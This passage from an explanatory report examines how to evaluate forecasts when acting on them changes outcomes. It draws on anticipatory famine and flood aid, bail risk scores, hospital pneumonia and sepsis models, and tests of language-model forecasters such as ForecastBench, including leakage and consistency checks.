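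Deciding when to send early cash requires knowing how likely a disaster is, as well as what the cash achieves. If *L* stands only for the loss that acting prevents, the rule from the first section, known as the cost-loss rule, simplifies to acting when the probability of disaster, *p*, is greater than *C*/*L*, where *C* is the cost of acting. If aid costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of losses, the threshold is 20%.

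In an invented example, ten disasters occur in 100 seasons. Forecast A gives many warnings and Forecast B very few.

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings | 25 | 3 |
| Disasters preceded by a warning | 9 | 3 |
| Warnings with no disaster | 16 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all 100 seasons | 83% | 93% |
| Net benefit if acting prevents $5 million each time | $20 million | $12 million |
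| Net benefit if acting prevents $2 million each time | −$7 million | $3 million |

An agency that follows Forecast A acts unnecessarily 16 times out of 25, but it still saves a net $20 million because it spends $25 million and prevents $45 million of losses. Forecast B is more accurate and never raises a false alarm, but it misses seven disasters, so following it saves $8 million less. If acting before a disaster prevents only $2 million of losses, the threshold for acting rises to 50%. Only 36% of Forecast A's warnings come true, so Forecast B becomes the better choice. Choosing between the two forecasts therefore requires an estimate of how much loss the aid prevents.

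Waiting can have the same effect. Forecasts often become more accurate as a disaster approaches, but less of the damage can still be prevented. Suppose acting costs $1 million. A warning that is right 40% of the time and early enough to prevent $5 million in losses is worth $1 million on average (0.4 × 5 − 1). A later warning that is right 80% of the time but prevents only $1.5 million in losses is worth $200,000 (0.8 × 1.5 − 1).

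The rule changes if the agency would have sent the same money after the disaster anyway. Acting early then costs extra only when no disaster comes, and the benefit is just the extra good that comes from earlier timing, *G*. Acting early pays when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *G*).

If $1 million of early cash does $250,000 more good than the same cash later, *p* must be above 80%. This assumes that money sent in vain does no good, but poor families benefit from cash even when no flood comes. If the $1 million still does $500,000 of good in that case, the threshold falls to 67%. The small and temporary gains in Nepal and Bangladesh suggest that flood triggers there need fairly reliable forecasts, though nobody has yet put a dollar value on those gains.

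Trials that start when a trigger fires can't be used to estimate *p*. The AEA RCT Registry's *Impact Evaluation of the Pilot Forecast-based Financing in Nepal* explains that even the choice of river basins depended on which trigger fired. Floods followed the triggers in Nepal, Bangladesh and Nigeria, so none of these trials measured the cost of a false alarm. In Nepal and Bangladesh, WFP also chose both groups of recipients before the flood. Waiting until after a flood allows aid to go to the households that were hit, and Christian and colleagues note that their comparison leaves out this advantage.

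### Triggers that use famine projections

Agencies often use food-security projections to trigger early action on drought because rainfall alone doesn't show how people will be affected. In June 2020 the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, released early-action funds for Somalia when projected food insecurity passed set thresholds. Seyffer and colleagues attribute the projected food insecurity to the combined effects of Covid-19, desert locusts and flooding. FEWS NET's projections from that summer were less accurate than usual across the countries it covers. But the money may have prevented some of the food insecurity projected for Somalia, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that OCHA acted in vain.

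Other triggers have two conditions. Ethiopia's plan requires high projected food insecurity and evidence that drought is contributing to it. A Red Cross plan for Somalia, approved in 2024, requires a drought forecast and a high score on an index based on FEWS NET projections, weighted by population. Requiring both conditions reduces how often an agency acts in vain, but it also means that no money is released when war or high prices cause a crisis without a drought.

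The Somali plan reached its trigger in January 2025, just as FEWS NET went offline, and Anticipation Hub reports that the partners had to consider using the IPC instead. Both sources use the same scale, but in some southern and central districts FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 in 20 to 30% of months between 2017 and 2025, while the IPC did so in at most 10%. An agency that switched from FEWS NET to the IPC but kept a Phase 4 trigger would therefore release money less often in those districts, even if hunger had not changed.

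Agencies can adjust the IPC threshold until it would have released money as often as before, but this only makes sense if the old frequency was right. The cost-loss rule gives a better test. If the rule's threshold is 20%, the additional warnings from FEWS NET should come true at least 20% of the time. Even if 45% of all FEWS NET's Emergency projections came true, the additional ones might do so much less often. Evaluators can only estimate this rate from later assessments, which include the effects of any aid that the warnings brought.

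### The ethics of withholding aid

Relief agencies hold that they should address suffering wherever they find it, so refusing aid to some people for research is hard to defend if there is enough for everyone. Pople and colleagues gave this as a reason for not randomising in 2020. They instead used a restriction that WFP would have faced anyway, and nobody lost aid because of the study.

Randomising the timing of payments reduces the problem. FSN Network's *Testing the Impacts of Forecast-Based Financing/Anticipatory Action in Nepal* (2023) describes a plan to pay 70 villages early and 70 later, so that every household in the study got help. The later group waited about six weeks. Cash often takes two or three months to arrive after floods, so the trial probably didn't make them wait longer than usual. But they still went without money during weeks when it improved other households' diets.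 Each trial that finds such a benefit makes the next one harder to justify. The design also limits what researchers can learn, because no untreated group remains once the later payments arrive.

When an agency can't reach everybody at once, drawing lots is a fair way to choose whom to help first among people in equal need. For the 2015 trial in Niger, village leaders drew identical envelopes at a public meeting to decide which groups of villages would start in April. In a famine, needs are rarely equal. An agency can pay the worst-hit districts first and draw lots among the rest, but the trial then provides no evidence about the places where aid matters most.

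Cut-offs make a lottery unnecessary. In Niger, a government scheme pays out when a satellite drought index falls 10% below its long-term median, according to the World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash*. A village at 10.1% below gets cash, while one at 9.9% below gets none despite having practically the same drought. If enough villages fall close to the line, researchers can compare those on either side. The result applies only near the line, and the method fails if people can influence which side they end up on. IPC phases are therefore a poor cut-off, since working groups seem to have moved some areas to just below the line for Crisis. The method also doesn't work when one river gauge triggers payments for a whole region, as it did in Bangladesh in 2020.

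### Why floods are easier to study than famines

A river flood can be forecast several days ahead, and it has a measurable peak and a fairly clear boundary. Ordinary aid usually comes weeks or months later, which leaves time to compare people who have received cash with people who are still waiting. Researchers can choose the villages in advance and survey them within weeks.

A famine develops over many months, from causes such as drought, war and prices, so there is no obvious point when aid stops being early. Other agencies may reach the comparison group, and the aid being tested can affect that group too, through grain prices and migration. Fighting can keep surveyors out. A delay in aid that means a few weeks of poorer meals after a flood could kill people in a famine.

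Deaths are also rare enough to require very large trials. Suppose one person in 10,000 dies each day without early aid, and early aid cuts this by a quarter. Over 90 days, 0.9% of people who get aid later would die, compared with about 0.7% of those who get it early. Researchers would need about 24,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if they randomised whole villages. That is roughly 4,500 households per group, while the first survey in Nepal covered 2,212 in total.

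People may also be less sure what to do with early aid in a drought than in a flood. Before the flood in Nigeria, households could reinforce their shelters and move their belongings. Humphrey and Kurtz recount that during the drought that began in the Horn of Africa in 2021, many Somali herders knew the forecast but hesitated to act on it. They would lose out by selling animals early if the rains improved, and they might run into fighting if they moved. Cash could have helped them buy food without making either choice safer. Applying the flood results to drought is therefore risky, yet the World Bank reports that anticipatory schemes cover more people against drought than against any other hazard.

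## Risk scores in courts and hospitals

Researchers get few chances to test a forecast against a flood or drought. Courts and hospitals handle far more cases, and many already use computer risk scores. Their decisions also keep researchers from seeing some outcomes, much as aid keeps them from seeing what would have happened without it.

Bail is the best-studied example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. Evaluators can check whether released defendants missed a court date or committed a crime, but they can't learn whether jailed defendants would have done so if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this gap its name. The labels are the outcomes, and they are selective because they exist only for cases decided a particular way.

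Past records can test a model where it is stricter than the people who made the decisions, but not where it is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes this problem from his experience at a company that made small loans. He could check whether the borrower repaid when an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, but not when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, because that loan was never made.

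### Comparing a model with strict judges

Kleinberg and colleagues, who named the problem, used this asymmetry in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of more than 750,000 cases in New York City. They trained a model on released defendants to predict who would miss court, the only risk that state law then told judges to consider. Which judge a defendant saw depended largely on who was on duty, so lenient and strict judges at the same courthouse had similar cases. This allowed a comparison called contraction.

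In an invented example, two judges each see 10,000 similar defendants.

1. The lenient judge releases 9,000 people, and 900 of them miss court. The strict judge releases 8,000, and 720 of them miss court.
2. Evaluators rank the lenient judge's 9,000 released defendants by the model's score and jail the riskiest 1,000 on paper.
3. They look up what those 1,000 people did. Suppose 300 of them missed court.
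4. That leaves 8,000 people released, as many as the strict judge released, and 600 missed court dates instead of 720.

The model does better at the same release rate. The evaluators did not have to guess any outcomes, because the lenient judge had released everyone the model would have jailed.

In New York, the model could have matched the strict judges' reduction in missed court dates by jailing about half as many extra people. The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation, which applied the model to all defendants. There, the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. The calculation required outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers assumed these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If judges jailed people for good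 reasons that the records leave out, the figures are too high. The researchers did not need that assumption to find that judges released almost half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and that 56% of those released missed court.

Contraction assumes that the judges see similar defendants, so it fails if lawyers can steer cases towards a lenient judge. It also keeps in jail everyone the lenient judge jailed, so it can test a model that jails additional defendants, but not one that replaces the judge. It can't test a policy that releases more people than the most lenient judges do.

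The researchers also raised the objection that judges may care about more than the outcome the model predicts. A judge might jail a low-risk defendant to protect a frightened witness, or release a riskier one who looks after small children. The researchers found that the model could also reduce every category of crime they checked, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities, but they could not test goals that nobody recorded.

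*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that, instead of simply ordering jail or release, a judge may also set bail that the defendant may or may not be able to pay. A defendant who pays goes free but has a financial reason to return to court, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what would have happened if they had been released without bail.

### What later bail studies found

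Later work supports the finding that many judges predict badly. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, set out conditions under which researchers can identify systematic prediction mistakes. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make such mistakes, according to Courthouse News. This is a weaker claim than saying a model would beat the average judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it.

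A randomised trial gave a less favourable picture of risk scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. A lottery determined whether the judge saw a score based on age and criminal history, along with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant on a signature. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 76% when the judge had. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, and the score did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions.

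When a judge releases someone who then misses court, the error is on record, but nobody can see the error when a judge requires bail from someone who would have returned anyway. The trial can still measure the difference between its two groups, as an invented example with 1,000 defendants in each shows.

| | Without the score | With the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had to post bail | 250 | 270 |
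| Released and missed court | 100 | 95 |
| Would miss court if everyone were released | N | N |
| Had to post bail unnecessarily | 250 − (N − 100) = 350 − N | 270 − (N − 95) = 365 − N |
| All wrong decisions | 450 − N | 460 − N |

Nobody knows N, but the lottery makes it roughly equal in the two groups, so it cancels out. The score leads to ten more wrong decisions, whatever N is. If unnecessary bail is less serious than a missed court date, evaluators can give it a smaller weight, and N still cancels out.

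This cancellation is not possible for a score that replaces the judge, because nobody ran that system. In the group without the score, 9.4% of all defendants had to post bail although the score recommended release. The score might have been right about all of them or none, so using that group alone would leave a range 19 percentage points wide. D'Amour notes that combining both groups in the trial narrows the range, and gives a tighter answer than contraction, the 2017 approach of comparing a model only with the most lenient decision-maker. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* likewise treats contraction as a heuristic. But newer methods still need assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) again finds that evaluators can give only a range when judges know things that are not in the data.

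A range can still be enough to show whether the judge or the score makes fewer errors. In Dane County, when the outcome was violent crime, following the score's recommendations automatically would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made. Without the score, the judge released 20.7% of all defendants against its recommendation, and evaluators know what those people did. Suppose 6% of them committed a violent crime. The recommendations would then have been wrong for about 19.5% of all defendants and right for about 1.2%, which puts them 18 points behind the judge. Another 9.4% of defendants were recommended for release but not released by the judge. Even if the recommendations were right for all of them, they would still be about nine points behind.

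The Dane County result conflicts with the New York study less directly than it seems to. Kleinberg's team compared the model and the judges at equal release rates, while the Dane County score recommended cash bail for 36% of defendants and the judge required it for 25%. A stricter rule imposes bail unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants well. The recommendation also combined the risks of missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes, so bail for someone likely only to miss court counted as an error when the outcome measured was violent crime. The trial is good evidence against letting that recommendation replace that judge, but weak evidence about whether a model can rank defendants better than judges do.

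The answer also depends on how bad an unnecessary bail decision is compared with wrongly releasing someone. For violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge preferable if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 0.35 times as bad. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63 times. They did not find the score clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

A judge may also follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistake if an algorithm recommended the decision. A change in decisions is therefore not evidence that judges learned anything new from the score.

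### The patients who looked safe

Hospitals can still observe outcomes for treated patients, but treatment has changed those outcomes. In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One system produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than average.

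Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule and treated asthma as a sign of low risk might have sent these patients home, where their risk would have been much higher than average.

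An ordinary accuracy test could not reveal the error, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see and correct it. They feared that the neural network contained similar errors that nobody would find.

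Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients, and the asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspected the same cause. But inspecting a model works best when experts already know that a pattern is wrong. Doctors know that asthma does not protect people from pneumonia, but famine analysts may not know whether a district looks safe only because of aid.

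### Did the sepsis alarm warn anyone?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. One of the most widely used alarms in US hospitals, the Epic sepsis model, updates each patient's risk score every 20 minutes. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of them.

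The team scored the same alarm with three cut-offs. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to detect sepsis) as a sign that clinicians had begun to act.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
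| Only those before clinicians had begun to act | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the precision of 5% is about what the hospital would get by flagging patients at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had begun to act before the patient met the formal definition, so an alarm could come before "onset" but after clinicians had already responded. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspected the alarm relied on data that reflected clinicians' own suspicions. Epic replied that several organisations had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. Such evidence is more relevant than the AUC to deciding whether to use the alarm.

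The figure of 0.47 may understate the model's performance because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients with sepsis met the definition after a median of five hours. Those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so many of them had much longer to reach a high score. The team partly accounted for this by comparing patients with similar amounts of data and by testing a simpler model.

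Newer studies suggest that the alarm has improved. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the alarm's second version at four health systems. When evaluators scored it against the time clinicians recognised sepsis, the AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 in Michigan, with similarly small falls at the other sites. Correct alarms preceded recognition by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site.

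The choice of cut-off time still matters. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found little or no fall in AUC when it counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. But under one definition of sepsis, counting only those made before the first lactate test reduced the AUC to 0.75.

The choice of what to count as a prediction also affects a model's measured accuracy. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, scored the second version of the sepsis model on 31,951 stays. The AUC was 0.86 and precision was 14.5% using each patient's highest score before onset, but they were 0.62 and 4% using every prediction. The first method suits a ward that reacts once, when a patient first crosses the alert threshold, and the second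 suits one where staff consult the score all day.

A model that predicts sepsis hours before its formal onset may still be of little use. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians, who would start antibiotics an average of seven hours before patients met a common definition of sepsis. A model that predicted this onset six hours ahead would, on average, alert clinicians an hour after they would have started treatment.

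Counting only early predictions keeps clinicians' actions from influencing the forecast, but those actions can still change the outcome. An early alarm that prompts successful treatment can be counted as false, just as a famine warning can be when food aid prevents the famine.

### Retraining on altered records

Hospitals need to update their models as patients and treatments change, but the new records include the effects of the old model. Suppose 40% of patients with certain symptoms develop sepsis, until the model's alarm prompts doctors to give antibiotics early and the rate falls to 10%. A model retrained on the latest year of records rates these patients as low risk and may stop flagging them. If doctors then wait longer to treat them, their risk of sepsis rises again.

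Including older records in retraining can help. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes research in which retraining on the full history performed better than updating with recent data alone. In the example, three years of records from before the alarm and one from after it give an average risk of 32.5%, which is much closer to 40% than the average from the latest year alone. But after nine years with the alarm, the average would be 17.5%. Old records also go out of date. The same review describes simulations of shifts such as Covid-19, in which retrained sepsis models did better than ones left unchanged.

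Retraining can bias a model in a way that checking its predictions against new outcomes would not reveal. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated a recommendation system that began with an unbiased model. Positive decisions made the predicted outcome more likely, and negative decisions made it less likely. With repeated retraining, the model came to predict these altered outcomes, and its estimates of the original quantity settled about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for the other.

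Retraining can also remove whole groups from the data, which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls a sampling feedback loop. If a bail model overestimates one group's risk, so judges jail everyone in that group, no new outcomes arrive to correct the model. If it underestimates a group's risk, judges release those people and the error soon shows up as missed court dates. Retraining therefore corrects underestimates of risk more readily than overestimates.

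These examples show what can go wrong, but simulations can't show how often it has happened in real hospitals or courts.

### Which methods could work for famine warnings

Scoring forecasts made before action begins would be the easiest method to adopt, since evaluators mainly need the dates of forecasts and aid deliveries. In Baidoa, food aid reached 43% of people between April and June 2022, before the September famine projection. Warnings issued before that aid arrived would better test whether forecasters saw the danger first. Evaluators should also check whether a model relies on signs of agencies' concern. For example, admissions of malnourished children can rise because hunger has worsened or because an agency has opened a clinic. Some aid is nearly always present, so evaluators would have to decide in advance how large an increase counts as action.

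Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers is harder because donors choose where to work instead of being assigned districts at random. The closest thing to a change of judge may have come in January 2025, when FEWS NET stopped operating and partners in Somalia considered switching to IPC projections, which reached Phase 4 less often. The shutdown originated in Washington and was unrelated to Somali weather. But US aid was interrupted at the same time, so later outcomes can't isolate the effect of a stricter trigger.

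There are also too few cases. In the bail example, the gap between 600 and 720 missed court dates is too large to be chance. With 100 defendants per judge instead of 10,000, the counts would be about six and seven, a gap that could easily be chance. Famine findings are far rarer than missed court dates, and neighbouring areas are not independent cases. Contraction might work for testing a model that chooses which households receive aid. An agency could randomly assign villages to field teams that differ in how readily they give aid, then test the model using data on later diets, which would measure hunger but not famine.

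The Dane County design would be even harder to copy because it requires the score to affect the outcome only through the judge's decision. Famine warnings are public, and they may lead traders to hold back grain or families to leave.

If the worst places always get aid, positivity fails there and more data would not help. When experts always make the same decision, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using their agreement to fill in the missing outcomes. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, evaluators assume that such defendants would have offended if released. For famine, evaluators would have to assume that any district all donors rush to help would have starved without aid, which would make the gravest warnings correct by definition.

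## Testing AI forecasters before the outcome is known

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can give a probability for almost any question put into words. An aid agency could ask one how likely famine is in a district this season, and how likely it would be without aid. Most machine-learning famine models can't estimate the second probability, because they predict outcomes that already reflect the usual aid. A language model will give an estimate, but if aid arrives, nobody can check that estimate against what happened. Evaluators therefore need tests that work while the real question is unresolved.

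### Questions that resolve soon

Evaluators can ask a model about other events that will be settled within weeks and score those answers. The usual measure is again the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70%, saying so gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while claiming 90% gives 0.25.

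*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. A new round starts every two weeks. Half of each forecaster's score comes from questions generated from data series, such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED, a database of armed conflict, and half comes from questions on betting markets and forecasting sites. One example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* is whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties within about four months.

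ForecastBench compares the models with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April 2026, superforecasters scored 80.3 on the market questions, on a 100-point scale, and the best AI system scored 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July the top system overall, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically level with the superforecasters and ranked above them on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically level with them overall.

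The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The institute extrapolates from those forecasts to newer questions, and says this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in how the comparison turns out, but its point about teams is based on a randomised trial.

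A test with fresh human forecasts gave much the same result. In the summer of 2026, a team of ten professionals competed against a team of the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is easily small enough to be chance. A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The best models are therefore about as good as the best people on questions of this kind.

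It is less clear how much of that skill is the models' own. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each market question, and Good Judgment points out that one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of 527 forecasters had beaten the price they were shown by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so they may be level on market questions partly because neither improves much on the market price. An agency asking about a district in Somalia would probably have no market price to give the model.

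### From short questions to famine

Some of ForecastBench's questions are about conflict, which analysts need to forecast to make famine projections. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of an early list of 6,402 questions came from ACLED and asked whether conflict would increase in a particular place and period. By July 2026, 17 AI systems ranked above the superforecasters in early results on the data-series questions. Those results pool conflict with share prices and other series, though, so they don't show how well the models forecast conflict. The questions also follow a few templates, and a forecaster can do fairly well on them by extending the recent trend, whereas a famine warning is most useful when the trend is about to change.

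Foreseeing rare events also does little to improve a forecaster's average Brier score. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a 50% chance and 50 with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these base rates scores 0.25 on the 50% questions and 0.0475 on the 5% questions, for an average of about 0.15. Perfect forecasts on the 5% questions would improve the average to 0.125, but improving from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions would improve it to about 0.10. Since the IPC confirms famine in far fewer than 5% of its assessments, a model could rank first without foreseeing any famine. Evaluators should report scores for rare and severe outcomes separately.

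Donors also need conditional forecasts, such as the risk of famine if aid falls. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on them. The experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 still thought models were behind top superforecasters on these questions, and the experts were preparing a new test.

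In a simulated world, evaluators can observe outcomes that they can't observe in real life. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. They gave models a report on a game at turn 60, asked about later turns, and then let the game continue. They could also copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and run it again. The real-world equivalent would be to run the same drought twice, once with food aid and once without.

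Across nine models from 2025, the average Brier score was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead. It was 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns, both worse than always answering 50%. The models made almost no errors on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly. They also underestimated how badly things could go. The models were asked for a treasury level that a civilisation had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, treasuries fell below that level in about half of cases.

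Skill on short real-world questions only partly carried over to the game. Models that scored better on ForecastBench's data-series questions tended to do better at forecasting the game 30 turns ahead (correlation 0.63). At 150 turns the correlation was 0.17, too weak to distinguish from chance, though it rose to 0.48 at 210. If the pattern holds outside the game, a donor could use ForecastBench to choose a model for next month's forecast, but not for a forecast covering the whole lean season.

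The results on interventions are mixed. When Lee and colleagues told the nine models about a change they had made to the game, the average forecast moved slightly closer to the outcome. But a tenth model, Claude Opus 4.5, forecast worse when the prompt described a real change of government (Brier score 0.360) than when it contained a meaningless condition (0.165). These were small pilots, and newer models may do better. The game is also easier to forecast than famine in one respect, because its computer-run civilisations follow fixed rules and never react to a published forecast.

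### How the answer leaks into tests on past events

Evaluators can test a model on past events, including famines, without waiting for outcomes. They give the model only the information available at an earlier date, ask it what happened next, and score its answers at once. The difficulty is keeping later knowledge out of the test.

A model trained on text written in 2024 may have learned that the IPC did not find famine in Gaza that June, so a correct "forecast" dated March would not show that it can forecast. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, but Paleka and colleagues found that these dates are unreliable. One version of GPT-4o had an official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it described a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents on 15 November. They acknowledge that the answer could have been a guess, because newspapers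 were already discussing a possible visit in October.

Many forecasting systems search for news, which can also leak information from after the chosen date into the test. Evaluators limit the results to pages from before that date, but websites update old pages without changing the date. Even a correctly dated page can reveal something about later events, because today's search engine determines which old pages appear first. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, a year before the pandemic made it famous. A search for a Somali district in early 2011 could bring up drought reports in the same way, because the famine later made them important.

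A small leak can matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses AIA Forecaster, a system that scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. If the system read ten results for each question and the leaks fell at random, about 15% of questions would have had at least one leak.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 wants to test a model on the question "Will the IPC find famine in this district before 2030?" They can score it now only if the answer is already yes, so a model that can tell the test uses only settled questions can deduce the answer without any information about the district. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and 10% in another were answerable this way. Questions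 written afterwards from news reports have a related bias, since newspapers give more coverage to famines that happened than to those that didn't. In one such set, simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by using shortcuts in the questions.

Several designs reduce these leaks:

- Use only events from after the model's release, which is a safer limit than the stated training cutoff.
- Search a fixed archive of documents saved at the time, with a simple search method that has learned nothing from later events.
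- Include a question only if evaluators could by now have confirmed any of its possible answers.
- Repeat the test over several separate periods, because one drought or one election can decide many answers at once.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) followed part of this advice. They tested a system built on GPT-5.1 on questions published between May and July 2026, well after that model came out, and limited its news searches by date. Some later information could still have got past the date limits.

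Confirmed famines are so rare that few are left after applying these rules. A test on past events could use the far more common lower phases, but a model might do well by repeating FEWS NET's published outlook. Using the outlook would be legitimate because it was available at the time, but an agency could not learn from such a result what the model adds. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring a model's advantage over the human forecasts it could have seen. For famine, evaluators could give every model the FEWS NET projection and score only the improvement over it.

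Archiving new forecasts and waiting avoids leakage altogether, as ForecastBench does. Neither approach reveals the untreated outcome.

### When 60, 10 and 70 do not make 40

Evaluators can also check whether a model's forecasts fit together, which requires no outcome at all. Suppose a model gives these answers about one district:

- The risk of famine if no aid comes is 60%.
- The risk of famine if aid comes is 10%.
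- The chance that aid comes is 70%.
- The overall risk of famine is 40%.

The first three answers determine the fourth, which should be

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 7% + 18% = 25%.

At least one of the four answers must therefore be wrong, though the arithmetic doesn't identify which. The overall risk would be 40% if the chance of aid were 40% instead of 70%, or if the risk with aid were 31% instead of 10%. Changing only the risk without aid would not work, because it would have to be 110%. An agency could point out the inconsistency to the model and ask it to reconsider, months before anyone knows what happens in the district.

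The sum is valid only if "if aid comes" means the seasons in which aid would in fact come, but a donor usually wants to know the effect of sending aid with all else equal. The two differ when aid goes to the worst places first. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe a forecaster who thinks mask mandates save lives but expects governments to impose them when deaths are high. This forecaster could sensibly predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

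If the model's 60% and 10% describe the effect of sending aid, the overall risk could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, even if aid never causes famine. It would be 10% if aid reached every case it could save, and 40% only if aid went first to the places where it made no difference. A forecast of 40% would be coherent but hard to believe. Evaluators need to settle what each question means before they call the answers inconsistent.

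In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten such rules into an automatic test. They measured the size of each violation partly by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. They tested models from 2024 on questions with known outcomes to see whether the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. In the table, 1 would mean that inconsistency tracked the Brier score perfectly, and 0 that it did not track it at all. Each range covers two ways of measuring inconsistency.

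| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance of A and B together equals the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 to 0.67 | −0.36 to −0.13 |
| The overall risk matches the risks with and without a second event, as in the famine case | 0.20 to 0.77 | −0.11 to 0.06 |
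| All ten rules combined | 0.62 to 0.85 | 0.49 to 0.66 |

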